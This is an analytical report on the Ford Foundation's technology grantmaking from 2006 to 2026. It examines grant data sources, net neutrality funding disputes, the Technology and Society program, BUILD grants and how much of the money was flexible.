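# Ford Foundation grants for technology and AI, 2006 to 2026

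## What Ford's grant records show and leave out

The Ford Foundation is a private foundation based in New York that funds nonprofit organizations in the United States and abroad. Edsel Ford, son of the carmaker Henry Ford, started it in 1936 with $25,000, according to Lake (2026) in *The $18 billion Ford Foundation is getting its biggest overhaul since 2015*. Bequests from both men in the 1940s made it one of the largest foundations in the world. It later sold its stake in Ford Motor Company and has no tie to the company now. It held $18.6 billion in assets at the end of 2025 and approved $773 million in grants that year, according to its *2025 Audited Financial Statements and Footnotes* (2026). It has ten regional offices in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East.

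Ford's technology program has had two names. It was called Internet Freedom from 2015, when Darren Walker, then the president, reorganized the foundation around inequality. Ford announced at the time that 35 initiatives had become 15 lines of work, and Nonprofit Quarterly listed "Internet freedom" among the seven areas they would serve. The program has been called Technology and Society since 2018, when Ford adopted another program structure. Walker set up Technology and Society to build the field of public interest technology, according to The Star's *Ford Foundation president declares plans to step down* (2024). Public interest technology is the use of technical skill in government, charities and universities to serve the public.

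Ford may be phasing out that second name. In October 2026 Walker's successor, Heather Gerken, announced seven new funding areas, none with technology in its title. The closest is "Information as a public good". The site menu on the Ford Foundation's *Deep South Today* (2026), a web story published the month before, still listed Technology and Society. Lake reports that Ford will release its strategies for the new areas in stages during 2027.

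### Where the numbers come from

Ford has not published a complete series of its technology giving, so anyone who wants totals has to build them from several kinds of records that count different things.

The main record of Ford's grants is its online database, which has a page for each grant. Ford gives two incompatible descriptions of its contents. The *Grants Database* page offers "all of our grants awarded since 2006", but the *Grants database FAQs* say it includes only active grants, meaning those whose grantees still owe Ford a report. For older grants, the FAQs refer readers to annual reports for 1950 to 2012, tax returns from 2011 on, and an archive in Sleepy Hollow, New York, for 1936 to 2006.

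The first description looks closer to the truth. The database has a page for a $700,000 grant that Ford approved in February 2015 for Freedman Consulting, which did research and coordination for the "Internet rights sector". The grant ended that December, but the page carries a note about the 2018 program structure, so Ford kept it up for years afterward. The note also explains how Ford labels grants made between 2006 and 2018, which would be pointless if none of those grants were still in the database. For recent years the database seems nearly complete. DevelopmentAid's *Top grantees and funding priorities of the Ford Foundation in 2024-2025* counted 3,716 grants for those two years in the version of 9 April 2026, or about 1,860 a year, close to Ford's own count of 1,797 for 2022.

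None of this proves that the database includes every grant since 2006. Readers can't use it to tell a missing grant from one Ford never made, so totals for the early years are best read as minimums. The database also omits new grants until Ford has made the first payment.

For some years Ford has totaled its own grants in a summary called "grantmaking at a glance". The 2022 summary lists $715 million in total and divides it by program, and by US and international. The program amounts add up to about $728 million, which is $13 million more than the total, while the program grant counts add up to 1,649, which is 148 fewer than the total number of grants. Two notes on the Ford Foundation's page explain that some money counts under more than one program and that some grants belong to none. A single program's figure, such as the $69 million for Technology and Society that year, may therefore include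 money that is also counted under another program.

Form 990-PF, the yearly US tax return of a private foundation, lists grants too, but the Ford Foundation did not post its 2024 return until 28 November 2025. Grantable's *The Ford Foundation*, a profile on a site for grant seekers, counts 4,007 grants in that return, more than the database shows for 2024 and 2025 together. This is probably because the return lists grants on which Ford paid something that year, including instalments on grants from earlier years. Adding up the lists from several returns would count many grants two or three times.

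The audited accounts come out sooner, around the middle of the following year, and have the most reliable totals. They are of little use for tracking technology grants because the statement of activities combines all approved grants on one line.

The last source is Candid, a US nonprofit that collects grant records from many foundations and codes each grant by subject, place and type of support. This coding makes it possible to compare foundations, but a Candid total for "technology" may not match Ford's because the two organizations sort grants separately. It is unclear whether Candid has ever published a count of Ford's technology or AI giving.

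### One record, field by field

In April 2023 Ford approved a grant to Public Knowledge, a Washington group that works on internet and copyright policy. Ford's record of this grant is among its clearest.

| Field | Entry | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | General support, followed by a description of work on free expression, an open internet and affordable access | The first two words make the money flexible |
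| Total amount | $950,000 | The whole commitment |
| Grant approval | $950,000, April 2023 | The year in which the grant counts |
| Start and end | April 2023 to March 2025 | Two years of work |
| Grant type | Regular | Not a BUILD grant |
| Topic | Technology | A subject tag; many grants have several |
| Benefiting location | United States | The place the grant should help, which may not be where the grantee is |

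The record has no payment dates. If Ford spread the money evenly, Public Knowledge received $475,000 in each of the two years, but a table by year of approval shows all $950,000 in 2023 and nothing in 2024. In such a table, an organization that receives consecutive two-year grants will seem to lose Ford's support every other year. For a single grantee, a total over several years is much more reliable than any one year's figure.

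The topic "Technology" is different from the program "Technology and Society". A grant with three topics appears in full under each, so totals by topic overlap, as totals by program do.

### Records that mislead

In November 2024 Ford approved a grant to Data & Society, a New York research institute that studies the social effects of data and automation, but Ford's record lists the amount as $0. The grant runs from June 2025 to May 2026 and is part of BUILD, Ford's program of five-year flexible grants with extra money for strengthening the recipient organization. An amount of $0 makes no sense, because Ford's database includes a grant only after its first payment. The money may be listed in an earlier record, though this is a guess. BUILD commitments ran for years, and Devex's *The Ford Foundation's BUILD initiative is over, but its influence isn't* (2025) reported that Ford still meant to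 distribute the remaining $130 million it had committed through 2026. It is sensible to treat the amount as unknown, leave the record out of averages, and read any total for Data & Society that relies on it as a minimum.

When Ford moved to the 2018 structure, it tried to match earlier grants to the new programs and filed those without a direct match under "Other Grantmaking". It matched the Freedman grant to Technology and Society, a program that did not exist until years after the grant ended. A search by program will therefore miss some early internet grants, and a rise in "Technology and Society" giving around 2018 could be partly a result of how Ford relabelled older grants. Ford recommends looking at a grant's topics instead of its program. On recent grants, "Other Grantmaking" means that the money came from outside any program's budget.

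Location is even harder to determine. All four records discussed in this section name the United States as the benefiting location. DevelopmentAid, however, found that the database does not give a region of impact for each grant, so it used the funding office (the Ford office that made the grant) instead. The US office made 2,618 of the 3,716 grants of 2024 and 2025, or 70%. But that office, in New York, can pay for work in other countries, so the figure does not support DevelopmentAid's conclusion that North America "gets" 70% of the grants. It is also a share of the number of grants, not of dollars. Where a record has no benefiting location, the place is unknown, and substituting the funding office could make Ford's giving look more American than it is.

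Even a complete record of Ford's grants names only the first recipient. The largest grant that DevelopmentAid found for 2024 and 2025, at $15 million, went to Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, which makes grants and runs projects for others. The organizations that eventually spend such a grant may not appear in Ford's database. This affects any ranking of who received the most, because pooled funds (money from several foundations, granted out under shared decisions) are often held by intermediaries of this kind.

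### Approved and paid

Ford's giving in a year can be measured by grants approved or grants paid. The approved total counts the full amount of each grant in the year Ford decides to make it, while the paid total counts the money Ford pays out during the year, whenever it approved the grants.

The Ford Foundation's *Financial Statements and Report of Independent Certified Public Accountants* gives separate 2024 figures for grants approved and grants paid. Ford began the year owing $594.2 million on grants it had already approved. It approved another $770.7 million and paid out $833.6 million, so it owed $531.3 million at the end of the year. Ford's giving for 2024 can therefore be correctly reported as either $771 million (approved) or $834 million (paid).

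The grants Ford books in a year can also exceed the cash it pays out. Ford's tax return for 2021 reports $1,114 million in grants on the books and $905 million in cash. Comparing the booked figure for 2021 with the cash figure for 2024 would make Ford's giving appear to have fallen by a quarter, when on a cash basis it fell by about 8%.

Writers often confuse approvals with payments. DevelopmentAid describes Ford as "distributing" $768 million in 2024, which fits the amount approved but is well below the amount paid. Grantable's total of $844.7 million, taken from the 2024 tax return, is closer to the amount paid but still $11 million above the payments in Ford's accounts.

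The accounts leave out a conditional grant until Ford decides that the grantee has met the condition. Such a grant can be approved in one year and enter the accounts in the next, so even two totals of "grants approved" may differ a little. Sums built from the database are always sums of approvals, because a grant appears there once its first payment is made and the database doesn't show later payments.

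### Sorting grants by type of support

How much of the money was flexible? The database has no field for this. "Grant type" separates BUILD grants from regular ones, but the Public Knowledge grant is regular and fully flexible. The purpose text has to decide, by these rules:

- General support: the text offers general support, or general operating support, to the grantee as a whole. The description of the grantee's mission that usually follows does not change this.
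- Core support: the text offers core or general support to a program or unit that it names, inside a larger organization. A research center at a university is the usual case. Core support with no unit named counts as general.
- Project support: everything else, including texts that do not use the word "support" at all. The Freedman grant, which begins "For research", belongs here.
- Mixed: the text combines general or core support with project support. The Data & Society record does, with general support first and then "project support for institutional strengthening".

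Mixed grants are listed separately because Ford records only one amount for the whole grant. Counting them as general support would overstate the flexible money, but counting them as project support would be worse, since a BUILD grant is among the most flexible that Ford makes. The flexible share is therefore given as a range, from general support alone to general support plus core and mixed grants. If a program gave $60 million in general support, $10 million in core and mixed grants and $30 million for projects, between 60% and 70% of its money was flexible.

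The low end of the estimate excludes core support because the label can be applied loosely. In August 2021, for example, Ford approved $650,000 for the Non-profit Technology Enterprise Network, which helps charities use technology. Ford recorded this grant as core support, but for a named program to train Ford's own grantees, which makes it hard to distinguish from a project grant.

These rules do not depend on how long a grant lasts, but Ford's newest commitment does. In November 2026 the Ford Foundation committed at least half of its yearly program budget to multiyear general operating support, which it defines as lasting three to five years. The purpose text of the two-year grant to Public Knowledge clearly describes general support, but the grant would not count toward that half because it is too short.

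## Internet rights and net neutrality grants, 2006 to 2017

Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should treat all data alike, regardless of sender or content. A provider that follows it can't block a website, slow it down or sell faster delivery to that website's competitors.

In 2010 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US phone and internet networks, adopted net neutrality rules. An appeals court overturned them in January 2014 (Lentz 2016, *Funding Net Neutrality Advocacy*). On 26 February 2015 the FCC approved stronger rules, which treated internet providers as "common carriers", like phone companies. Many of the groups that campaigned for the stronger rules had received Ford money. Around the time of the vote, three parties published figures for this funding. The highest was nearly five times the lowest, and all three included money for purposes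 other than net neutrality.

### Three counts of the money

The lowest figure comes from the Ford Foundation's 2015 statement *Proud to support net neutrality*. Ford said that its grants to "organizations working to preserve net neutrality" had averaged around $4 million a year over ten years, or about $40 million in all. The wording suggests that Ford counted all its grants to those organizations, whatever they were for, but nobody can check this because Ford did not list the grants.

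*Ford Foundation pours millions into net neutrality to guarantee billion-dollar investments*, a December 2014 article by Peterson and Ossowski for the news site Watchdog.org, counted $46 million in Ford grants to groups that supported net neutrality from 2007 to 2014. According to the version republished by Lincoln Daily News, the reporters first added up Ford's grants to the more than 40 nonprofits that had signed a July 2014 letter to the FCC, which came to about $39 million. Grants to other supporters of net neutrality, such as Citizen Engagement Lab and Color of Change, made up the rest.

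This method counts every grant to a group, including money for unrelated work. The National Consumer Law Center signed the letter, so the total includes its $4.8 million from Ford. In July 2012 Ford also approved $872,500 for Citizen Engagement Laboratory to develop projects that increase the democratic participation of communities of color, and it did not tag that grant "Technology".

Peterson and Ossowski's figure averages $5.75 million a year, 44% more than Ford's. Ford's total is smaller even though its ten years include all eight of the reporters' years, so the difference in years can't explain the gap. Ford must have counted fewer groups, fewer of their grants, or money paid instead of money approved.

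The Media Research Center, a conservative media watchdog, published by far the largest figure, $196 million, in NewsBusters' *Soros, Ford Foundations ‘Lavish’ $196 Million to Push Internet Regulations* (2015). That total covers 2000 to 2013 and combines funding from Ford and the Open Society Foundations of the financier George Soros. The entries add up to $113.6 million for Ford and $82.8 million for Open Society.

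Ford's part averages $8.1 million a year, double Ford's own figure. It includes almost $34 million in total for Harvard and Columbia, because the center counted general donations to universities where prominent supporters of net neutrality worked. Without the two universities, Ford's part falls to $5.7 million a year, almost the same as Peterson and Ossowski's figure. The two figures are close partly by chance, since the counts cover different groups and years.

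| Count | Years | Funders | Which grants | Total | Ford's money per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | Ten years to early 2015 | Ford | Apparently all grants to the groups | About $40 million | About $4 million |
| Peterson and Ossowski | 2007–2014 | Ford | All grants to the groups | $46 million | $5.75 million |
| Media Research Center | 2000–2013 | Ford and Open Society | All grants to most groups; general donations to some universities | $196 million | $8.1 million |

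The center soon changed how it described its figure. In February it had written of money given "to pro-net neutrality groups". By March, *FCC Cites Groups Funded by Soros, Ford Foundations 206 Times* (Rossell, 2015) described the same $196 million as money the foundations had spent "advocating for increased Internet regulation". The total can't support that description because it includes general gifts to Harvard. Rossell also gave a figure of $71 million for groups that the FCC cited in its new rules, but this too combines both foundations and grants for all purposes.

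Ford's net neutrality funding is hard to count separately because very few of its grants name the issue. In September 2013, Ford approved $175,000 for the Center for Cultural Power to build grassroots support for net neutrality and online privacy. In January 2015, it approved $75,000 for the Fight for the Future Education Fund to raise public awareness of net neutrality. These two grants total $250,000, which is certainly too low as an estimate of Ford's funding for the issue, because groups with general support could spend it on the campaign without Ford's records showing it.

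Helen Brunner, founder of the Media Democracy Fund, a pooled fund for internet policy work, gave a better estimate. When Lentz asked how much the fund had put into net neutrality since 2006, Brunner first said that in some ways it was the entire budget, since all of it had built up the groups that fought the campaign. She then gave a more specific figure of about $5 million since the January 2014 court ruling. That money came from many funders, including Ford and Open Society. The Hewlett Foundation's *New Venture Fund* (2014), for example, records a $400,000 grant for the Media Democracy Fund's work on open internet and access. Ford's share of the $5 million is unknown.

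### The critics' case and Ford's reply

Peterson and Ossowski argued that Ford stood to profit from rules it was helping to bring about. Ford had invested early in Google through venture capital firms, and it still owned shares in Google and Microsoft, companies the reporters expected to benefit. They also pointed to personal ties. Gigi Sohn oversaw Ford's grants for media policy and technology from 1999 to 2001 and left to found Public Knowledge, which Ford then funded. By 2014 she was advising the FCC's chairman. Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, was a Ford trustee while Ford was funding his World Wide Web Foundation.

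The Media Research Center objected to the policy, which it saw as government control of the internet, and to the foundations' influence on it. It quoted Phil Kerpen, president of American Commitment, as saying, "The biggest money in this debate is from the liberal foundations." Kerpen's group had organized a large share of the public comments against the rules.

Ford denied any connection between its investments and its grants, as Peterson reported in The Federalist's *World’s Second Largest Private Foundation Denies Crony Philanthropy*. Ford told a trade publication that outside managers made its investment decisions independently of its programs. Its spokesman, Joshua Cinelli, told Peterson that board members don't make grants, that Ford's mission guided its giving, and that presenting it otherwise was "disingenuous". After the vote, Ford said its grants were a small fraction of the "tens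 of millions" internet providers spent each year on the other side, and it credited the public for the outcome.

Peterson's own figures make the profit motive look weak. Ford's direct holdings in Google and Microsoft were worth about $17.8 million at the end of 2013, less than 0.2% of its $10.9 billion endowment. Ford had also bought nearly $3 million of stock in Comcast, which opposed the rules, though Peterson answered that Comcast already had to observe net neutrality as a condition of its merger with NBC Universal. However, the $17.8 million excludes anything Ford held through venture funds. Cinelli's claim that investment and grantmaking were "completely separate" was also too strong, because Walker, who ran the foundation, sat on the board's investment committee.

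The two sides also disagreed about scale. Peterson and Ossowski wrote that Ford's contribution was "not far behind" the lobbying of all the major telecommunications firms combined, but they gave no figure for the firms. Their $46 million figure was an eight-year total for all kinds of work, so if the providers did spend tens of millions a year, Ford spent far less.

### The largest recipients

No published total covers all of Ford's internet grants in these years. Forty-three grants that Ford approved to 14 organizations between July 2008 and October 2017, for internet rights and related technology work, total $40.3 million. This set is incomplete and omits, for example, the $1.4 million that Peterson found Ford gave Free Press in 2013. The amounts below are therefore minimums, and they exclude increases that Ford approved after 2017.

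| Grantee | Years of approval | Total approved | Largest grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| New America | 2009, 2010, 2010, 2012, 2013, 2014, 2015, 2016, 2017, 2017 | $10.2 million | $2.8 million |
| Free Press | 2009, 2010, 2012, 2015, 2016, 2017 | $6.8 million | $2.2 million |
| Public Knowledge | 2008, 2012, 2016, 2017 | $6.0 million | $3.7 million |
| Mozilla Foundation | 2013, 2014, 2015, 2015 | $4.5 million | $3.4 million |
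| New Venture Fund, for the Media Democracy Fund | 2015, 2015, 2017 | $4.5 million | $2.3 million |
| MediaJustice | 2017 | $2.6 million | $2.6 million |
| World Wide Web Foundation | 2012, 2013, 2014, 2016 | $2.1 million | $0.8 million |
| Association for Progressive Communications | 2008, 2009, 2014 | $1.5 million | $0.6 million |

New America, a Washington think tank, probably received the most by any count. Adding the Media Research Center's figures for 2000 to 2013 to the later grants in the set gives New America $17.2 million, Public Knowledge $9.6 million and Free Press, an advocacy group for media and internet policy, $8.9 million. That reverses the order of the last two, so their ranking is uncertain. New America's total also includes grants for work on subjects other than technology.

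Ford's $1.4 million for 2013 equaled nearly 60% of what Free Press had spent the year before on pay and benefits, which were only part of its budget. Peterson and Ossowski mistakenly wrote that Free Press got close to 60% of its funding from Ford, as the follow-up in The Federalist shows.

Some of the smaller grants funded work on newer subjects. In October 2015 Ford approved $180,000 for Data & Society to bring civil rights leaders together with technologists and study how new uses of data affect areas such as housing and criminal justice. A year later Ford approved another $500,000 for its work on data and fairness. Ford gave the Center for Democracy and Technology, which works on privacy and free expression online, $150,000 in 2014 for consumer privacy and the same amount in 2015 as general support. In 2012 Ford approved $300,000 for Citizen Engagement Laboratory, partly to connect black-run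 radio stations and partly to challenge corporate control of the internet.

### New America and the move to larger grants

Nearly all of New America's technology money in these years was for its Open Technology Institute, at first called the Open Technology Initiative. Five of its ten grants show how the support changed:

| Approved | Amount | Length | Average per year | Type of support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
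| January 2009 | $50,000 | 1 year | $50,000 | Project |
| July 2014 | $1,320,000 | 2 years | $660,000 | Core |
| May 2016 | $950,000 | 2 years | $475,000 | Mixed: project and core |
| August 2017 | $1,750,000 | 2 years | $875,000 | Mixed: general, core and project |
| October 2017 | $2,800,000 | 4 years | $700,000 | Core |

The 2009 grant paid for four research, communications and networking projects. All the grants up to 2013 were for projects, including $1.2 million in 2012 to study the effects of surveillance technologies. In 2014 Ford began to support the institute itself, but it did not give general support until August 2017, in a grant that also included core support for TechCongress, which places technologists with members of Congress.

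Ford's largest grant in 2017 was 56 times the size of its 2009 grant, but most of the growth in yearly support had come by 2015. In June 2015, Ford approved a one-year grant of $900,000 that overlapped with the second year of the 2014 grant. If the grantee spent the money evenly, it had about $1.56 million from the two grants for that year. The two 2017 grants together provided $1.58 million a year while they overlapped.

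Grants to other organizations followed the same pattern. Public Knowledge got $900,000 for one year in 2016 and $3.675 million for four years in 2017, or about $919,000 a year. Free Press got $700,000 for 2015 and $2.1 million for the next three years, which is also $700,000 a year. Ford was making longer commitments, many of them under BUILD. It approved $14.9 million of the $40.3 million in 2017, though some of those grants ran into 2021 or 2022.

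General support made up 40% of the $40.3 million, and the flexible share rises to 84% if core support and mixed grants are included. The gap is wide because Ford often supported one program inside a larger organization, such as the Media Democracy Fund inside the New Venture Fund. Among these grants, Free Press, Public Knowledge and MediaJustice received only general support, while New America received no grant that was purely general support.

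### NetGain

Two weeks before the FCC vote, Ford hosted the launch of NetGain, a partnership with the MacArthur, Knight, Open Society and Mozilla foundations. According to the Ford Foundation's *Leading foundations join together to launch initiative*, the five together were already spending about $50 million a year on internet and technology issues. They agreed to coordinate that work and chose public interest technology as their first subject.

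A year later, Open Society Foundations' *Five Major Foundations Announce Groundbreaking Plans to Develop Public Interest Technologists* reported $18 million in grants for the field. Only $1.25 million of this was joint money, and the five foundations had given the other $17 million separately over the preceding year. The joint money funded five grants of $250,000 each, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Grant Makers Seek a More Web-Savvy Nonprofit World* (2016). The NetGain Partnership names the projects: a training program for executives run by Mozilla and the MIT Media Lab, a study of technologists' careers through Code for America, a student fellowship through the Media Democracy Fund, a research network at Harvard, and TechCongress.

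None of these announcements states how much of the $17 million came from Ford. One likely candidate is the $3.39 million that Ford approved in March 2015 for the Open Web Fellows, a program run with Mozilla to train "public-interest technologists" for nonprofits. The grant fits the subject and period and would be a fifth of the total, but no published list confirms that the partners counted it. Mozilla was both a NetGain partner and a Ford grantee, so the total could count the same money twice, once when Ford granted it and again when Mozilla passed it on.

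### Where the money went

Ford named the United States as a benefiting location on 34 of the 43 grants, worth $36.1 million, and Worldwide on 19, worth $19.7 million. These overlap because 14 grants have both tags. Without double counting, the $40.3 million divides like this:

| Benefiting location | Grants | Amount | Share of the $40.3 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States only | 20 | $19.3 million | 48% |
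| United States and Worldwide | 14 | $16.8 million | 42% |
| Worldwide or a foreign region, without the United States | 8 | $3.7 million | 9% |
| Unclear | 1 | $0.5 million | 1% |

Ford doesn't divide a grant's amount between its listed locations, so the American share could be from about half to about nine tenths. The location tags are also inconsistent. Public Knowledge's 2008 and 2012 grants are tagged only United States, while its 2016 and 2017 grants are also tagged Worldwide, although their stated purpose is much the same.

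American organizations also received most of the $3.7 million for work outside the United States. New America, Mozilla and the World Wide Web Foundation received $2.7 million, and the other $1 million went to the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international network that works on internet access and rights.

APC is one of Ford's oldest grantees in this field, with support since 1997 according to APC's *Ford Foundation*. In 2008 Ford approved $465,000 for APC to study how regulating online content affects women's use of the internet in several countries, especially where it concerns sexuality. In 2009 Ford approved $500,000 as "final support" for APC's internet policy program. Later support included $550,000 from Ford in 2014 for campaigns on internet rights in the global South. APC also lists Ford projects on sexual and reproductive rights online from 2012 to 2014 and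 on feminist internet policy in 2016 and 2017. Neither is among the 43 grants, so APC's $1.5 million total is also a minimum.

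## The Technology and Society program, 2018 to 2023

When Ford set up the Technology and Society program in 2018, several internet groups still had years left on grants it had approved in 2017. The new program continued to fund work on net neutrality, broadband access and surveillance. By 2021 it also covered biased algorithms, disinformation and the maintenance of shared code that hospitals, banks and social media rely on.

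The earliest known figures for the whole program come from *Technology & Society*, a Ford Foundation fact sheet from January 2021. In its list, "PIT" stands for public interest technology.

| Line in the fact sheet | Figure | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | $14 million | One year |
| International | $7 million | Not stated, probably one year |
| PIT Catalyst Fund | $50 million | 2020 to 2022 |
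| BUILD budget | $38 million | Not stated, probably five years |
| Grantees | 118 | Not stated |
| BUILD grantees | 27 | Not stated |

The four amounts cover different lengths of time, so their sum, $109 million, is not the program's budget for any period. It is also unclear whether the $7 million is part of the $14 million or separate from it. The two counts of grantees probably overlap. If the 27 BUILD grantees are among the 118, nearly one grantee in four had a BUILD grant.

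Spread evenly, the Catalyst Fund comes to $16.7 million a year and a five-year BUILD budget to $7.6 million. Adding the annual budget gives a rough total of $38 million a year, or $45 million if the international money is extra. This estimate applies only to the period around 2021. The Ford Foundation's web page *U.S. and International Strategy* repeats the same figures without a date, so a reader could easily take them as current.

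### Totals for 2022 and 2023

The Ford Foundation's yearly grantmaking summaries include the amounts the program approved in 2022 and 2023. The sums, averages and shares below are calculated from those figures.

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| US grants | $65,691,106 (132 grants) | $49,414,787 (109 grants) |
| International grants | $3,694,167 (13 grants) | $7,434,080 (7 grants) |
| Program total | $69,385,273 (145 grants) | $56,848,867 (116 grants) |
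| Average grant | $478,519 | $490,076 |
| International share of the money | 5.3% | 13.1% |
| All Ford giving | $715 million | $609 million |
| Program's share of all Ford giving | 9.7% | 9.3% |

The program's total fell by 18% in 2023, but Ford's giving as a whole fell by 15%, so the program's share stayed nearly the same. The program made a fifth fewer grants, and their average size stayed about the same. These grants were larger than the average Ford grant, which was about $398,000 in 2022 and $321,000 in 2023.

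Ford's program totals overlap, so the shares of 9.7% and 9.3% are upper limits if Ford counts shared grants in full under each program. The 2023 summary repeats the warning that some program funding "is not mutually exclusive", although the program totals for that year add up to $599 million, $10 million less than the overall total. The totals can still overlap because they leave out at least 344 of the year's 1,899 grants, which belonged to no listed program. The money for those grants could easily exceed the amount counted twice.

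Both yearly totals are well above the $38 million to $45 million that the fact sheet implies. One likely reason is that Ford's second round of BUILD grants began in January 2022, and a five-year grant counts in full in the year it is approved. The Catalyst Fund was also in its last year in 2022. But neither explains the $57 million the program approved in 2023, so its regular budget may have grown after January 2021.

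It is unclear whether Ford ever published program totals for 2018 to 2021. The nearest substitute is a figure for the whole foundation. The Center for Effective Philanthropy (CEP), a nonprofit that surveys foundations' grantees, lists Ford's total giving as $534.5 million for its 2020 survey, which asked about grants active in 2019 (CEP 2025, *Ford Foundation 2024 Grantee Perception Report*). If technology had the same share then as in 2022 and 2023, the program gave about $50 million. This is a weak guess, since the program was new in 2019 and the Catalyst Fund had not started. The individual grants known from 2019 to 2021 total only $12.1 million.

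### Who received the money

Eleven non-AI technology grants from these years total $14.7 million. Nearly half of that went to a fund that passes the money on to universities.

| Recipient | Years of approval | Total | What the recipient does with the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Venture Fund, for a university challenge fund | 2019, 2019, 2020, 2021, 2022 | $7.2 million | Regrants it |
| New America | 2019, 2020, 2020 | $3.4 million | Spends it on its own programs and fellowships |
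| The Markup | 2021 | $2.5 million | Spends it |
| Public Knowledge | 2023 | $950,000 | Spends it |
| Non-profit Technology Enterprise Network | 2021 | $650,000 | Spends it |

This list is very incomplete, so the real ranking could be quite different. The listed funding that Ford approved in 2022 and 2023 totals $2.6 million, or 2% of the program's published total for those two years. None of the ten grants with a database record is a BUILD grant, although BUILD had a $38 million budget for technology. The list also includes no money for the Civil Rights, Privacy, and Technology Table, a group of advocates and technologists that Ford chose in the 2021 fact sheet as the example of its work.

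The university fund, called the Public Interest Technology University Network Challenge Fund, pays colleges to develop courses, research and work placements that lead students toward technology jobs in the public interest. The Hewlett Foundation, which also paid into it, describes it as a project with several funders, sponsored by the New Venture Fund. That sponsorship is why Ford's database lists the New Venture Fund as the grantee.

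The Ford Foundation's first grants to the fund were small, with $500,000 approved in April 2019 and another $550,000 that October. The network announced its first awards the same month, according to New America's *$3.1 Million Awarded to Grow Field of Public Interest Technology* (2019). Twenty-one colleges and universities received 27 grants worth $3.1 million, an average of about $115,000 per grant. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, named Ford as one of seven funders in its notice *Public Interest Technology University Network receives $3.1 million*. Ford's two known grants could have covered at most about a third of the awards.

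In August 2020 the Ford Foundation approved a much larger grant of $4 million, which it raised by $250,000 in 2022. New America's *Public Interest Technology Gets a Boost* (2020) reported that the network made 25 more awards in November 2020, worth nearly $4 million in all. Ford probably did not pay for the whole round, despite the similar amounts, because its grant ran until August 2024 and other foundations were also contributing. Two smaller Ford grants followed, of $700,960 in 2021 and $1,151,456 in 2022.

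A total of public interest technology funding that includes both Ford's grants to the New Venture Fund and the awards to universities counts Ford's dollars twice.

New America helped found the university network and award the network's grants, but it used its own Ford funding for its own work. In 2019 the Ford Foundation approved a grant to New America of $650,000, later raised to $685,000, for fellowships and for technology projects with local governments and nonprofits. In August 2020 the foundation approved $2 million for New America's public interest technology program. It added $250,000 to that grant in 2022, bringing the average to $562,500 a year over four years.

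In August 2020, Ford approved a separate one-year grant of $500,000 to New America, which it described as general support for the whole organization. None of New America's ten technology grants up to 2017 had been purely general support, so this was a change, though a small one compared with the money for a single program.

The grants for public interest technology that Ford approved from 2020 to 2022 total $8.4 million, counting the university fund and New America's program. None of the grant descriptions mentions the $50 million Catalyst Fund, so it is unclear how much of this money came from it. If all of it did, these grants account for about a sixth of the fund, and the recipients of the other $41.6 million are unknown.

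The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom that investigates technology companies, announced its Ford grant in *The Markup Takes On Tech Inequities with $2.5 Million Grant* (2021). It planned to use the money for its reporting and for a way of measuring its web traffic that protects readers' privacy. The announcement does not include the length of the grant, so its yearly value is unknown. The total was about five times the program's average grant in 2022 and 2023.

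Ford also funded research on open source code, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. In 2021, Ford, the Sloan Foundation, Open Society Foundations, Omidyar Network and Mozilla announced $1.3 million for 13 research projects, according to the Ford Foundation's *Major Philanthropies Tackle Inequality by Strengthening How Open Source Code is Developed*. The table above omits this funding because the announcement doesn't break it down by funder.

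### How BUILD works

Ford's program staff chose BUILD participants from among existing grantees and invited them to join; organizations could not apply. Participants could spend the grant on salaries, staff training, financial systems or anything else that would strengthen the organization, costs that few funders cover. Each grantee also received chances to work with other grantees and tools for assessing its own strengths and weaknesses.

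Most BUILD grants were worth between $1 million and almost $14 million, according to *The Ford Foundation's top BUILD grantees*, Si's (2025) analysis for Devex. The technology program's 27 grantees were near the bottom of that range, with an average of $1.4 million each from its $38 million budget, or about $280,000 a year over five years. The largest BUILD recipient that Si found, the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, received almost $21 million from two grants.

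Technology was also a small part of BUILD. The Ford Foundation committed $1 billion to the first round in 2016 and another $1 billion in 2021. If the $38 million all came from the first round, as the fact sheet's date suggests, it was less than 4% of that round.

Published totals for BUILD differ. Ford's summary for 2023 gives $1.5 billion since 2016, while Si gave $1.4 billion in July 2025. Si converted BUILD figures to 2019 dollars, which may explain why the later total is lower. In December 2025, Ford told Devex that 350 nonprofits in 30 countries had received a share of $2 billion. That figure matches the two commitments and includes money Ford had not yet paid out.

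### How much was flexible

The purpose texts allow only a rough estimate of the program's flexible money. The Markup's grant has to be left out, because the type of support is unknown. By the sorting rules used for the earlier grants, the other ten divide like this:

| Type of support | Grants | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 2 | $1.5 million | 12% |
| Core | 5 | $5.4 million | 45% |
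| Project | 3 | $5.3 million | 43% |

The flexible share is therefore between 12%, for general support alone, and 57%, with core support included.

The high end depends partly on how Ford worded its grants to the university fund. Ford described the 2020 grant as money "for" the fund and the 2021 and 2022 grants as "core support for" it, but the three descriptions list almost identical activities. Treating every grant to the fund as project support would lower the high end from 57% to 41%.

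But these ten grants include no BUILD money, which was certainly flexible. BUILD made up 17% to 20% of the yearly budget estimated from the 2021 fact sheet. Adding it at that weight raises the high end to about 65%, or to just over 50% if the university fund's grants all count as project support. Between half and two thirds of the program's money was probably flexible, counting core support as flexible. The sample of ten grants is small, so a few large project grants could change this estimate a lot.

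CEP's surveys of Ford grantees provide a check, but only for Ford as a whole, because the published charts have no separate results for technology. In 2024, CEP contacted 3,491 grantees and 1,881 responded. Of those who responded, 51% described their grant as unrestricted, compared with an average of 29% among all the funders CEP has surveyed. The *Ford Foundation 2020 Grantee Perception Report* (CEP, 2021) gave a figure of 47%, from 1,467 responses.

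CEP also counted grants that were both unrestricted and at least two years long. The share of Ford's grantees receiving them was 18% in the 2012 survey, 22% in 2014, 32% in 2017, 36% in 2020, 44% in 2022 and 42% in 2024. The largest increase came between the surveys before and after BUILD began, which fits Ford's account of the program. But BUILD alone can't explain the increase, because only 187 of the 1,467 responses in 2020, or about 13%, came from BUILD grantees. Ford must also have been giving more unrestricted multiyear grants outside BUILD.

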